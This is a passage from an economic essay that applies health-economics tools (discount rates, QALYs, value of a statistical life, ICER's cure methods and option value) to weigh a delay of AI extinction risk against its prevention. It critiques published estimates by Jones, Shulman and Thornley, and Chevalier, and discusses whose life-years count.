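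Applying the exception to AI would be inconsistent. Preventing an otherwise certain extinction would meet all the conditions, but a ten-year delay would not. With constant mortality of 2.5%, the next ten years would then be worth 8.2 discounted years per person as part of prevention but only 7.5 as a delay, although they are the same ten years. If a benefit had to last thirty years to qualify, extending a treaty from just under thirty years to just over would make it about a quarter more valuable. Comparisons of delay with prevention should use the same rate for both.

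The choice of rate matters more than the exception. NICE took its 3.5% from the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on appraising public projects. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, gives the rate as the sum of 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people will be richer and an extra pound will matter less to them, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe.

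Little of this applies to a calculation of the life-years at stake in extinction. A year of healthy life does not obviously matter less to richer people, which is why the Green Book had a separate 1.5% rate for health. If the calculation already includes the risk of extinction, the 1% for catastrophe counts that risk twice. Without these two parts, the rate is 0.5%. With constant mortality, a ten-year delay is worth 45% as much as prevention at a 3.5% discount rate, 26% at 0.5%, and 22% without discounting.

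Freeman and Groom would nevertheless abolish the separate rate for health. They would convert health into money year by year and then discount it like everything else. If the value of a healthy year grows by 2% a year, they say, the result is practically the same. The Treasury has accepted their proposal to lower the standard rate to 3% (University of York, 2026). A discussion among health economists in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* explains that the analogy with money is awkward because nobody can save or trade health, and many people would accept slightly worse health now for better health when they are older.

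NICE does not have to use the Treasury's discount rate. ABPI quotes NICE as accepting that there was "an evidence-based case" for 1.5%, but keeping 3.5% because of wider policy implications. O'Mahony, Paulden and McCabe (2021) describe one such implication in *NICE's Discounting Review*. A lower rate makes long-lasting treatments look better value, so more of them qualify. If the budget stays the same, NICE might then have to lower the amount it will pay per QALY.

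Freeman and Groom also recommend a rate of 1.5% for projects that protect society from severe disasters, such as preparations for a pandemic. This might suit measures against an AI catastrophe better than NICE's exception, since it depends on the danger and not on how long the benefit lasts. The rate falls further for distant years, and on that schedule a ten-year delay would be worth about 31% of prevention, compared with 41% at their standard rates. But they justify the lower rate by arguing that help is worth more to a society that has become poorer, which doesn't apply to extinction because no society would be left to help.

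### Paying once for a benefit that may not last

In the United States, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an independent organisation, compares the prices of treatments with their benefits. Its *Value Assessment Framework* (2023) sets out its general methods. *Adapted Value Assessment Methods for High-Impact “Single and Short-Term Therapies” (SSTs)* (2022) covers treatments that take less than a year and may help patients for the rest of their lives, whether they cure a disease or only stop it from progressing. It doesn't cover cures that patients must keep taking. ICER considers SSTs hard to assess because they combine a short treatment with benefits that may last for decades.

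ICER gives cures no extra weight and discounts them at the usual 3%. It uses cure models by default where they are relevant, and focuses on how results change if the benefit fades. It presents an optimistic and a conservative scenario alongside its central estimate, changing only the assumptions about medical benefit, such as how long a cured patient stays well.

If ICER knows the price, it also calculates how long the benefit must last for the treatment to be good value. Suppose a single dose costs $2 million and gives a dying patient full health. At $150,000 per QALY, the patient must gain about 13 discounted QALYs, which takes 17 years of full health. Doctors can then judge whether 17 years is plausible, which is easier than estimating the duration from scratch.

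The same kind of calculation works for AI, even without a price. Suppose extinction is otherwise certain and immediate, and governments must choose between a treaty that delays it by twenty years and a safety method that has a 60% chance of working. If the method fails, everyone dies at once. The treaty achieves 41% of the value of preventing extinction, so to match it, the method must achieve 68% of that value when it works. According to the life tables, it would have to keep working for about 37 years. Someone who expects new kinds of AI to defeat any safety method within twenty years should therefore prefer the treaty, unlike someone who expects the method to work indefinitely.

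ICER also worries about how much credit a cure should get for the costs it saves. Treating severe haemophilia is so expensive that, by the traditional method, a cure for one form of it could be worth more than $80 million per patient. ICER therefore also reports results that credit the cure with only half of the savings, or with at most $150,000 of savings a year. It is partly concerned that the old treatment may have been poor value, in which case crediting the cure with the full savings would overstate its value. A permanent solution to AI risk would similarly save the cost of policing a treaty for decades. If the treaty was not worth its cost, counting the full saving would overstate the value of the solution.

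### A certain gain or a chance of a large one

Average QALYs are the same for four certain years of life as for a 10% chance of forty. In a similar example from ICER, the best existing treatment gives a patient a 2% chance of surviving for five years. A new one gives a 10 to 15% chance but is more likely to kill the patient early, so average QALYs are the same. Some patients would still value being able to choose the riskier treatment, an idea that health economists call the value of hope.

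ICER decided not to put a number on the value of hope. It thought that hope might partly duplicate benefits it already counted, that there was no settled way to measure it, and that such extras only add value. If every new treatment gets a bonus, the limit on cost per QALY should fall to compensate, but nobody can tell by how much. ICER therefore leaves the matter to its appraisal committees, which discuss it and vote.

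Some people prefer certainty instead. On the curve that Bostrom borrowed from health economics, each extra year is worth slightly less than the one before, so a patient with one year to live would value a 10% chance of forty more years about as much as 2.4 more years for certain. For someone who faces immediate extinction but would otherwise live another 45 years, a four-year delay would be worth as much as cutting the risk by about 17 percentage points, compared with 9 if all years count equally. For a person who prefers the gamble, each extra year would have to be worth more than the one before. Risk preferences could therefore favor either postponement or prevention, and assuming that everyone values hope, or that everyone dislikes risk, largely determines the result.

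### Staying alive until a cure arrives

A life-prolonging drug may keep a patient alive until someone discovers a cure. Economists call this benefit the option value of survival. Suppose a drug extends a patient's life from one year to five, and each year there is a 5% chance that a cure will appear and add thirty years. The drug raises the patient's chance of receiving the cure from 5% to about 23%, which adds another 5.3 years on average, more than the four years the drug adds directly. If the chance of a cure were 1% a year, the option value would be only 1.2 years.

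The value of the option therefore depends mostly on a forecast of medical progress. *How Novel Is ICER Methods Guidance on High-Impact, Single, and Short-Term Therapies?* (2020) compares ICER's methods with those of NICE and its Scottish counterpart, and finds that ICER's attention to option value is new. ICER asks its committees to consider option value too, but again without giving it a number.

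A pause could have the same kind of value, because it keeps people alive while researchers look for a way to make AI safe. The table assumes that extinction is certain and immediate without a pause, and that with one it is certain after ten years unless researchers have found a permanent solution by then. The gains are in years per person, calculated from the life tables.

| Chance of a solution in each year of the pause | Gain from the delay | Gain from the chance of a solution | Total |
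|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 2% | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 5% | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 10% | 10 | 23 | 33 |

In a one-year pause, a chance of about 2% of solving the problem is worth as much as the delay itself. Much of the disagreement about short pauses is therefore about whether a year of research has a 0.2% or a 10% chance of solving it.

Option value can also be negative. ICER warns that a treatment that fails may stop a later one from working, for example by triggering an immune response, and says people have already raised this concern about some treatments for haemophilia and childhood blindness. Similarly, the collapse of an AI pause could make governments unwilling to try again. Suppose a one-year pause cuts the chance of a later twenty-year treaty from 30% to 20%. If extinction were otherwise certain, people alive today would each gain an average of about one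 year of life from the pause and lose about 1.8 years from the lower chance of a treaty.

### One patient, one outcome

The arithmetic of life-years is the same whether people die separately or together, so the area between two survival curves and the cure model both apply to extinction. Results that depend on averaging over many patients do not apply. If doctors treat 100 patients who each have an independent 10% chance of a cure, about ten will recover, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in 30,000. If a policy has a 10% chance of preventing extinction, there is a 90% chance that it fails. A health service can ignore the risk in each patient's treatment because its gains and losses roughly balance out. A government deciding about extinction cannot rely on this averaging, so it has more reason to ask how people feel about risk.

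Patients can also choose different treatments, or refuse them, and NICE can limit its recommendation to the patients who benefit most from a drug. But the whole world would have to share a treaty or a safety method, even though people of different ages would choose differently. The next table shows the expected gain in years for the earlier choice between a twenty-year delay and a method with a 60% chance of preventing extinction for good.

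| Age now | Twenty-year delay | 60% chance of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.9 | 40.1 |
| 40 | 19.2 | 23.3 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 13.0 |
| 80 | 8.4 | 5.1 |

If they care only about their own years, the 10-year-old and the 40-year-old should choose the method, and the two older people should choose the delay. In a hospital, each of them could get the option they chose.

Health services can also learn from early patients, as NICE did with axi-cel, and drug companies sometimes accept contracts that tie payment to results. Neither approach works for launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to study the failure or claim a refund. Both could work for a pause. Governments could agree to pause for two years and renew only if safety research was making progress, with a threshold like ICER's, set in advance, for how much progress would justify the delay. NICE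 also asks its committees to consider the consequences of a wrong decision. Here, ending a pause too early may kill everyone, which is far worse than extending it a year too long and losing a year of whatever AI would have brought, including any lives it would have saved.

A drug that prolongs life usually has little effect on whether researchers elsewhere discover a cure, so economists can estimate the drug's benefit and the chance of a cure separately. An AI pause, however, may raise or lower the chance of a solution. In the ten-year example, lowering the yearly chance of a solution from 5% to 2% takes about eight years from the average person's gain, almost as much as the delay itself provides. A ten-year pause with a 5% yearly chance of a solution adds 24 years per person, more than the 18 added by a twenty-year freeze that stops useful safety research.

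## Money values and the published estimates for AI risk

NICE limits what a health service may pay for a year of healthy life, while American regulators usually price deaths, using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Environmental Protection Agency adds up what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, and stresses that this does not put a dollar value on individual lives. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so their VSL is $10 million.

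The value of a statistical life (VSL) is suited to small risks. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans would be worth more than a century of the country's GDP, which nobody could pay. Estimates of the VSL often come from changes in risk of about one in 10,000, so applying them to even a 1% risk of extinction means extrapolating to a risk about 100 times larger.

A related measure, the value of a statistical life-year, divides the VSL by the number of years a person has left. Someone with a VSL of $10 million and forty years to live has a life-year value of $250,000, if later years count as much as earlier ones. According to an EPA white paper (EPA 2017), the choice between the two measures matters because most policies extend lives, sometimes by twenty or thirty years and sometimes by one year or less, and the agency used the same VSL for all of them.

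### A 1% risk moved ten years later

Suppose a 40-year-old with a VSL of $10 million faces a 1% risk of extinction today and would otherwise live another forty years. Removing the risk for good is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000.

If a pause instead delays the whole risk by ten years, the person faces a 1% chance of death at 50. With a flat VSL of $10 million, which is the same at every age, the expected loss is $100,000, the same as at 40. The delay is worth about $3,000, and only because about 3% of 40-year-olds die of ordinary causes before 50 and so escape the later risk.

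With a life-year value, the thirty years the person has left at 50 are worth $7.5 million. The later risk costs $75,000, so the delay is worth $25,000. This is a quarter of the value of prevention, which is the right proportion because the delay secures ten of the forty years.

A flat value of a statistical life (VSL) therefore undervalues delay, as a count of deaths averted does. That count put a ten-year delay of an otherwise certain extinction at 8% of the value of prevention, instead of 21%.

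Analysts rarely notice the problem because they usually discount future losses, and discounting alone gives delay some value. At 3% a year, a $100,000 loss ten years from now counts as $74,400 today, so the delay is worth $25,600 under a flat VSL. The table shows the value of the delay at other rates, leaving out ordinary deaths during the ten years. Prevention is worth $100,000 in every row because the life-year value is set so that forty discounted years add up to $10 million.

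| Discount rate | Value of the delay with a flat VSL | Value of the delay with a life-year value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $25,000 |
| 1% | $9,500 | $28,800 |
| 3% | $25,600 | $36,900 |
| 7% | $49,200 | $52,700 |

At 3%, the flat VSL gives nearly the same answer as undiscounted life-years only because this person has forty years left. Counted in undiscounted life-years, a ten-year delay gives someone with eleven years left 91% of what prevention would, and a 10-year-old about 15%. A flat VSL discounted at 3% gives 26% for both, because it accounts for how much less people care about later losses but not for how many years each person has left.

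### The price of an older person's life

Life-year values handle postponement better, but they assign less value to older people's lives. At $250,000 a year, an 80-year-old with 8.5 years left has a VSL of about $2.1 million, a fifth of the 40-year-old's.

American regulators once tried a much smaller reduction. In 2003 the EPA analysed the Clear Skies programme, a plan to cut pollution from power plants. Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) reports that the agency valued the lives of people over 70 at $2.3 million and those of younger people at $3.7 million. Cato Institute's *What Are 750,000 Senior COVID Deaths Worth?* describes the same adjustment as a 37% discount but puts the cut-off at 65. The agency dropped the adjustment after older people and their organisations protested.

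The evidence for the discount was also weak. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*, it came from a 1982 British survey by Michael Jones-Lee. A 2002 study by the research group Resources for the Future found no such pattern in the United States, and Jones-Lee said he would no longer argue for his figure. John Graham, who oversaw regulation at the White House budget office, then advised agencies to stop using the discount.

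Later research does not support a constant value per year either. *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* estimates the VSL from the extra pay that American workers receive for dangerous jobs. In 2000 it was $3.2 million for workers aged 18 to 24, $9.9 million for those aged 35 to 44 and $3.8 million for those aged 55 to 62. After adjustment for differences between generations, the VSL varies less with age and peaks at $7.8 million at 46. The value of a life-year also rises with age and then falls. *A Tale of the Tails*, a 2024 paper on the very young and the very old, recommends life-year values for small changes in life expectancy but criticises arbitrary discounts for older people and proposed premiums for children.

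According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, federal guidance told agencies not to vary the VSL by age, but to consider also reporting life-year values. It told them to use larger life-year values for older people, without giving an amount. If the VSL is $10 million at every age, each remaining year of an 80-year-old's life is worth about $1.2 million.

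For any one person, this choice doesn't affect how delay compares with prevention, because the money value of a year of life cancels out. It matters when an analyst adds up gains across people of different ages or compares those gains with the cost of a measure.

### Jones's estimate

Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a risk of death of about 0.3%. Many AI experts believe AI poses at least as large a risk. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

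Whether to spend that much depends on what the money achieves, so Jones builds a model. A typical person has income y and spends x of it on reducing the risk of extinction. The one-off risk at the end of the ten-year period has probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, V is the value of life afterwards and β discounts it, at about 1% a year. The risk depends on spending through

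δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Without spending, the risk is δ₀. The parameter φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones has no data on this and chooses the values for illustration.

He cuts the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million because a 40-year-old would have only thirty years left when the catastrophe happened. After discounting, that is about 120 times a year's consumption. Half of the 1% risk can be removed, and removing it is therefore worth 0.5% of 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP.

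In Jones's baseline, the United States should spend 15.8% of its GDP every year for ten years. The figure falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk can be removed, and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2% instead of 1%. It is 16.9% if the danger comes after five years and 10.2% if it comes after twenty. Across ten million simulations with random values, including risks between 0 and 2%, the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

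The 15.8% doesn't fit the paper's other numbers. Ten years of such spending would cost about 1.6 years' GDP and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If removing half a percentage point of risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, removing a third of a point is worth only 0.4, so the spending costs about four times what the reduction is worth. The cause seems to be that the equation behind the result measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in years of consumption, which overstates the value of life tenfold. With consistent units, the best spending in the baseline is zero. The simulations appear to have the same problem.

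Jones's broader argument can still hold after this correction, but only if the risk is larger than his baseline value. With the corrected equation and his other baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that he cites, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones has not changed his conclusion. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

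The model includes no risk after the first ten years, so it can't represent a delay. Suppose the spending only moves the risk from year 10 to year 20. A person who is 40 today would then be 60, with twenty years left worth $5 million, or $4.1 million after discounting. The discounted value at year 10 is $6.8 million, so the delay is worth $2.7 million, or 40% as much as prevention. Jones's original equation then gives spending of about 6% of GDP instead of 15.8%. On the corrected equation, the risk has to exceed 6%, rather than 2.4%, before any spending is worthwhile.

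Lashkari (2023) raises a similar objection in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*. (The year on the slides must be wrong, since they discuss the 2025 paper.) He calls the model static and sketches an alternative in which a catastrophe can happen in every period and people learn about the danger while deciding how much AI to use. He also points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself. A pause, for example, is hard to represent as money spent on safety while progress continues at the same speed.

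### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest much more in reducing the danger, but doubts that VSLs measure what people would pay to avoid extinction. Jones has to assume that everyone's death is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. A country that spends on car safety or vaccines can also direct most of the benefit to its own citizens, whereas preventing extinction protects everybody.

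Asteroids are a test of this, because they could also kill everyone, and a country that deflected one would protect other countries too. In 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier guesses that such work has permanently halved the risk of an asteroid that would destroy the United States, from about 2.4 in a million a year to 1.2 in a million. Over ten years that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at a cost generously estimated at $3 billion. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

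Chevalier counts only ten years of benefits. If the reduction in risk is permanent, people alive today gain about 4.5 times as much as they would in ten years, assuming constant mortality of 2.5% a year. The implied value then falls to about $170,000 per life, before including the cost of continued monitoring.

Low spending doesn't prove that people place a low value on avoiding extinction. A 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center found that 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and Chevalier suggests that the public may be bad at judging very small risks. Her point about other countries is harder to answer. Most governments spend little or nothing on asteroid defence and rely on the United States and Europe. With AI, some might speed up their own development while others slow down, which would shift the source of the risk instead of reducing it.

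### Shulman and Thornley's estimate

Shulman and Thornley ask more narrowly whether a particular programme would pass the American government's ordinary cost-benefit test. The programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. The listed items cost about $320 billion over ten years, and they allow $400 billion for the programme.

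They expect the programme to cut the risk of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least five billion people) over the next decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. They support this guess by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

A catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

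These are cautious choices. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, the programme is worth more than twenty times its cost.

The benefit is much closer to the cost when counted in life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, the value used in a footnote, the benefit in the cautious case is $412 billion, barely more than the $400 billion cost. About a fifth of those life-years belong to people not yet born, and without them the benefit falls to about $330 billion, less than the cost. In the case with a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefit still exceeds the cost easily.

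Shulman and Thornley do not say whether the risk would come back. Suppose the 0.1 points that the programme removes from this decade all reappear at the end of the next one. The same $1.27 trillion of deaths then comes after twenty years instead of ten. Discounted at 7%, those deaths are worth $646 billion after ten years and $328 billion after twenty, so the delay is worth $318 billion, which is less than the programme costs. The delay would be worth $242 billion at a 3% discount rate and nothing without discounting.

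Measured in life-years, displacing the risk gives each American alive in ten years nearly ten more years, rather than the forty or so gained by preventing it. The $412 billion benefit falls to roughly $90 billion. If the programme removes 0.5 points of risk, the benefit is about $450 billion by this method and $1.6 trillion with the discounted VSL, so the benefit still covers the cost.

Only a one-off risk, such as the step to more powerful AI, can be merely postponed, so this is a pessimistic case for most of the programme. If a government stops monitoring waste water after ten years, the risk of a pandemic returns to what it would have been without the monitoring, but the pandemics avoided in those ten years do not happen later instead. A spared person then loses only about 5% of their life-years to the continuing risk.

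### Comparing the estimates

The table compares Jones's baseline with Shulman and Thornley's cautious case.

| | Jones | Shulman and Thornley |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1% that AI kills everyone | 1.85% that AI, a pandemic or nuclear war kills at least five billion people |
| Date | End of a ten-year period | Within a decade, valued at its end |
| What happens to the risk afterwards | Gone for good | Not stated, but spared people live ordinary lifespans |
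| Unit | VSL reduced to match the years left | Flat VSL, with a life-year version in a footnote |
| Discount rate | 1% | 7% |
| Value if the measure only moves the risk ten years later | 40% of the original | 49% with the flat VSL, about 22% in life-years |

The percentages in the last row are similar for Jones and the flat VSL, but for different reasons. Jones's percentage comes mostly from the ten years of life people gain, while the flat VSL's comes only from the 7% discount rate.

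Other estimates value only the permanent removal of the risk, not its postponement. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a future with risky AI to one in which people give up a share of their consumption every year, forever, to ensure that AI goes well. They find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to remove even a risk at the bottom end of experts' estimates. A pause that lowers the risk for only a few years would be worth much less.

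The published estimates disagree most about how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP, around $30 trillion, lowers it by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower it by at least 0.1 points, which is more than twenty times as much per dollar. Neither figure is based on measurements, and the gap between them matters more than whether a life is valued at $7 million or $12 million.

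In slides from August 2025, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Over ten years that costs each American about $2,900. Using his value for a life at the end of the period, the spending is worth the cost if it permanently lowers the risk by about 0.04 percentage points, or if it delays about 0.11 points of risk by ten years. It would meet both thresholds at Shulman and Thornley's rate of risk reduction per dollar, which implies a reduction of 0.25 points, but neither at Jones's own baseline rate, which implies about 0.01 points.

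## Whose years count: the old, the young and those born during a delay

Cost-benefit estimates for a future catastrophe usually count everyone alive when it comes, including some people who have not been born yet. The group of people alive today shrinks as its members die, while the group counted in these estimates loses the same people but also gains everyone born before the catastrophe.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that people alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. Applying this share to their $646 billion benefit leaves $517 billion, still more than the programme's $400 billion cost. This probably understates the benefit to people alive today, because Shulman and Thornley assign the same dollar value to preventing each death, and children born between 2025 and 2035 would have a fifth of the life-years but make up only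 about a tenth of the population.

The share falls quickly for later dates. The next table applies the life tables to the whole world, with an assumed 130 million births a year.

| Date of extinction | Life-years lost by people alive today (billions) | Life-years lost by people born since (billions) | Share lost by people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 372 | 0 | 100% |
| In 10 years | 292 | 90 | 76% |
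| In 20 years | 220 | 170 | 57% |
| In 40 years | 104 | 280 | 27% |
| In 60 years | 32 | 350 | 8% |

The choice of whose years to count therefore has little effect on the result for a catastrophe in the next few years, but it almost entirely determines the result for one sixty years away.

The two columns of losses add up to between 372 and 390 billion life-years in every row. To compare an extinction now with one in ten years, we need to follow the same people in both cases, because people alive today would live 80 billion life-years during the delay. Counting only the losses of whoever is alive at the time leaves out those years, so delay appears to achieve nothing, and a ten-year delay even appears to do slight harm. That count is the right one for asking how much it would be worth to prevent a catastrophe due in 2066, since many of its victims will be born before then anyway.

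The group of "people alive today" also changes over time. In ten years, it would include 1.3 billion children whom today's calculation leaves out. A LessWrong commenter worried about what happens if every generation counts only the people alive at the time. Slightly under 1% of people die each year, so someone who followed this rule might accept an extra 1% risk of extinction to get life-saving AI a year sooner. The commenter argued that if people kept following the rule, they would more likely than not be extinct within a century. Another commenter replied that they would not have to keep gambling, because a successful AI would prevent most of the deaths that had justified the risk. The reply is convincing if AI does prevent most deaths, but less so if each new system extends lives only modestly and carries a new risk.

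### Children born before the catastrophe

A child born in the third year of a ten-year delay lives for seven years and then dies with everyone else. If births continue at 130 million a year, the totals for a ten-year and a sixty-year delay are as follows.

| | Ten-year delay | Sixty-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained by people alive today | 80 billion | 340 billion |
| Children born during the delay | 1.3 billion | 7.8 billion |
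| Life-years they live before the catastrophe | 6 billion | 220 billion |
| Life-years they lose to it | 90 billion | 350 billion |
| Average life, out of an expected 74 years | 5 years | 28 years |

Counting only people alive today excludes children born during a delay. On this count, the ten-year delay is worth 21% as much as prevention, and the sixty-year delay is worth 91% as much.

Another view counts people who will exist whatever anyone chooses. If the alternative to a delay is extinction now, children born during the delay exist only because of it, so this view doesn't count them either. If instead extinction is due in sixty years and governments are deciding whether to prevent it, children born before then will exist either way, and prevention is worth about 386 billion life-years instead of 32 billion. But large policies change when people meet and have children, and a child conceived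 a month later is a different person. If we insist on exactly the same individuals, hardly anyone born more than a few years after the decision would have existed either way, so the view counts few people beyond those already alive.

A third view counts everyone who will in fact exist, so whether it counts children born during a delay depends on what governments do. If there is a delay, we can ask whether it was good for those children. If a short life is better than none, a ten-year delay is worth 86 billion life-years instead of 80 billion, and a sixty-year delay about 560 billion instead of 340 billion. If nobody can benefit from being brought into existence, the totals stay at 80 and 340 billion. Either way, the children have a strong interest in a permanent solution once they are born. After sixty years, preventing the catastrophe would still save about as many life-years as it would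 today, although counting only people alive today would make the problem look nearly solved.

Some people think that creating these children counts against a delay. In the comments on *guys i might be an e acc*, a reader asked whether the post's method implied that everyone dying now was better than everyone dying in a hundred years, when the population might be larger. The post's author accepted this, and asked how many young people it would be acceptable to "create and destroy in a fiery apocalypse" so that people alive now could have more years. The reader replied that a pause that halved the risk would mean far fewer deaths in an apocalypse, so anyone with this worry should favour pausing. The author then conceded that if the population stayed the same size, the date of the apocalypse would hardly matter.

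Concern for children born during a delay can make the delay harmful only if we count the years they lose and ignore the years they live. Counted this way, the ten-year delay does net harm, because people alive today gain 80 billion life-years and the children lose 90 billion. The same reasoning would count against having children at any time, because every child eventually dies and many die young. A more defensible version of the concern is that dying in an apocalypse could be so terrible that a short life before it is not worth living. That depends on how the catastrophe kills people, and there would be little reason to believe it if the catastrophe were sudden.

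In a 2003 paper on what is lost by delaying technology, Bostrom discussed which people to count. He pointed out that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. For someone concerned with these people, he argued, reducing the risk was very important but did not override everything else, since the loss was comparable to that from poverty, hunger and disease. He added that some of them might live long enough to enjoy a vastly better future, and thought it unwise to put the chance of this below 1%. This possibility gives people much more to lose from extinction, but also from slow progress, because they have to survive until the better future arrives.

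Bostrom calculated that if all possible future people count, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who counted only people alive today, and who thought safe AI would let them live for 1,400 years, would accept a delay of just under two years to lower the risk from 20% to 19%.

### Whether a year counts the same at every age

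Adding up life-years gives equal weight to a year of a baby's life and a year of a pensioner's. Under other views of fairness the weights differ, which can change the value of a delay.

One alternative is the "fair innings" view, which Bostrom traces to John Harris's 1985 book on medical ethics and a 1997 article by the economist Alan Williams. On this view, someone who dies before reaching a normal lifespan has been cheated of a fair share of years, so health services should give priority to people who would otherwise miss it. If a fair share is 70 years, a ten-year delay of extinction would allow about 600 million people, all now in their sixties, to reach it, while prevention would allow about six billion to do so. By this count, the delay is worth 10% as much as prevention, about half the percentage given by counting life-years.

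We could instead count every year before 70 and no year after it, so an 80-year-old would gain nothing from a delay or from prevention. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, because a person who has had about seventy years gains little from more. On this view, a ten-year delay is worth 73 billion life-years and prevention 282 billion. The delay's value rises to 26% of prevention's because the years after 70 come mostly from prevention.

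The full cup view also removes most of the reason to hurry towards AI that lengthens lives. A 20-year-old can already expect about 47 of the 50 years before 70. If safe AI guaranteed the other three and did nothing else, launching it would be better than never launching it only if the risk of extinction was below about 7%, compared with Bostrom's threshold of 97% for the average person.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan offers a different reason to weight years by age. He argues that how bad death is for someone depends on both how many good years they lose and how closely memories, plans and character connect them to the person who would have lived those years. A newborn has almost no such connections, so in his view death is less bad for a newborn than for a 20-year-old, even though the newborn loses more years. McMahan calls a person's stake in their future, weighted in this way, their time-relative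 interest.

This view makes extinction now somewhat less bad for babies, but when we apply it to a delay, we also have to count the years the delay provides. Suppose that a one-year-old's lost years count for 0.3 each and an eleven-year-old's count in full. The one-year-old would lose 0.3 × 75, or about 22 weighted years, if extinction happened now, and about 66 if it happened in ten years. Comparing only these losses makes the delay seem to triple the harm to the child, because it leaves out the ten extra years of childhood.

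For adults, McMahan's view works roughly like a discount rate, because most people are closely connected to the person they will be in ten years and less closely to the person they will be in fifty. On this view, a life of 1,400 years would also be worth much less than its length suggests, since the person living it a thousand years from now might share almost no memories or plans with the person alive today.

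### Priority for the worse off

A prioritarian holds that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, partly because the old and sick have less time to wait, and partly because people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. He adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations.

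It is less clear who is worse off when people differ only in age. Bostrom considers several measures:

- **Years left.** Old people have the fewest, so giving them priority favours an earlier launch.
- **Years already lived.** Young people have had the fewest, so this favours a later launch.
- **Total length of life.** People who will die youngest are worst off, whatever their age now.

Bostrom rejects the measure based on years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to the dose merely for having lived fewer years. Measuring the total length of life avoids this implication, since both patients would die at 30 without the treatment.

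If life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising as it has, Bostrom expects people now aged about 80 to have the shortest total lifespans without superintelligence. Children will benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will. Most people are younger than 80, so giving priority to people with short lives would on the whole reduce the weight given to the young in rich countries, which again favours an earlier launch. He is unsure whether this holds in poor countries, where many children die in infancy.

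This argument assumes that without superintelligence people would live out ordinary lives. If extinction is already on its way, the young have by far the shortest total lifespans, since extinction tomorrow would end a 20-year-old's life at 20 and an 80-year-old's at 80. Priority for short lives would then favour the young, who gain much more than the old from prevention or a long delay. Whether the prioritarian argument favours speed or caution therefore depends on what would happen without the launch.

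Bostrom accepts that the full cup view would make the best launch date significantly later. On that view, the extra centuries are worth less, the old have little to gain or lose, and the young could lose decades they would otherwise almost certainly have had. But he thinks the view confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. He sees no reason why years after 70 should be worth less if AI restored people's health and youth and their friends and families were still alive.

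He adds that even now, old people value their remaining time highly. In a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over by Tsevat and colleagues, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. Relatives and others who answered for the patients underestimated this reluctance, and patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less time.

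The study is good evidence against the idea that years in old age are worth little to the people who live them. It is weaker evidence against fair innings, since a patient can value another year highly and still agree that a child should have the treatment first. Bostrom's argument about restored youth depends on rejuvenation happening. If safe AI brought cleaner energy and better software but left ageing as it is, it would give no new reason to reject the full cup view.

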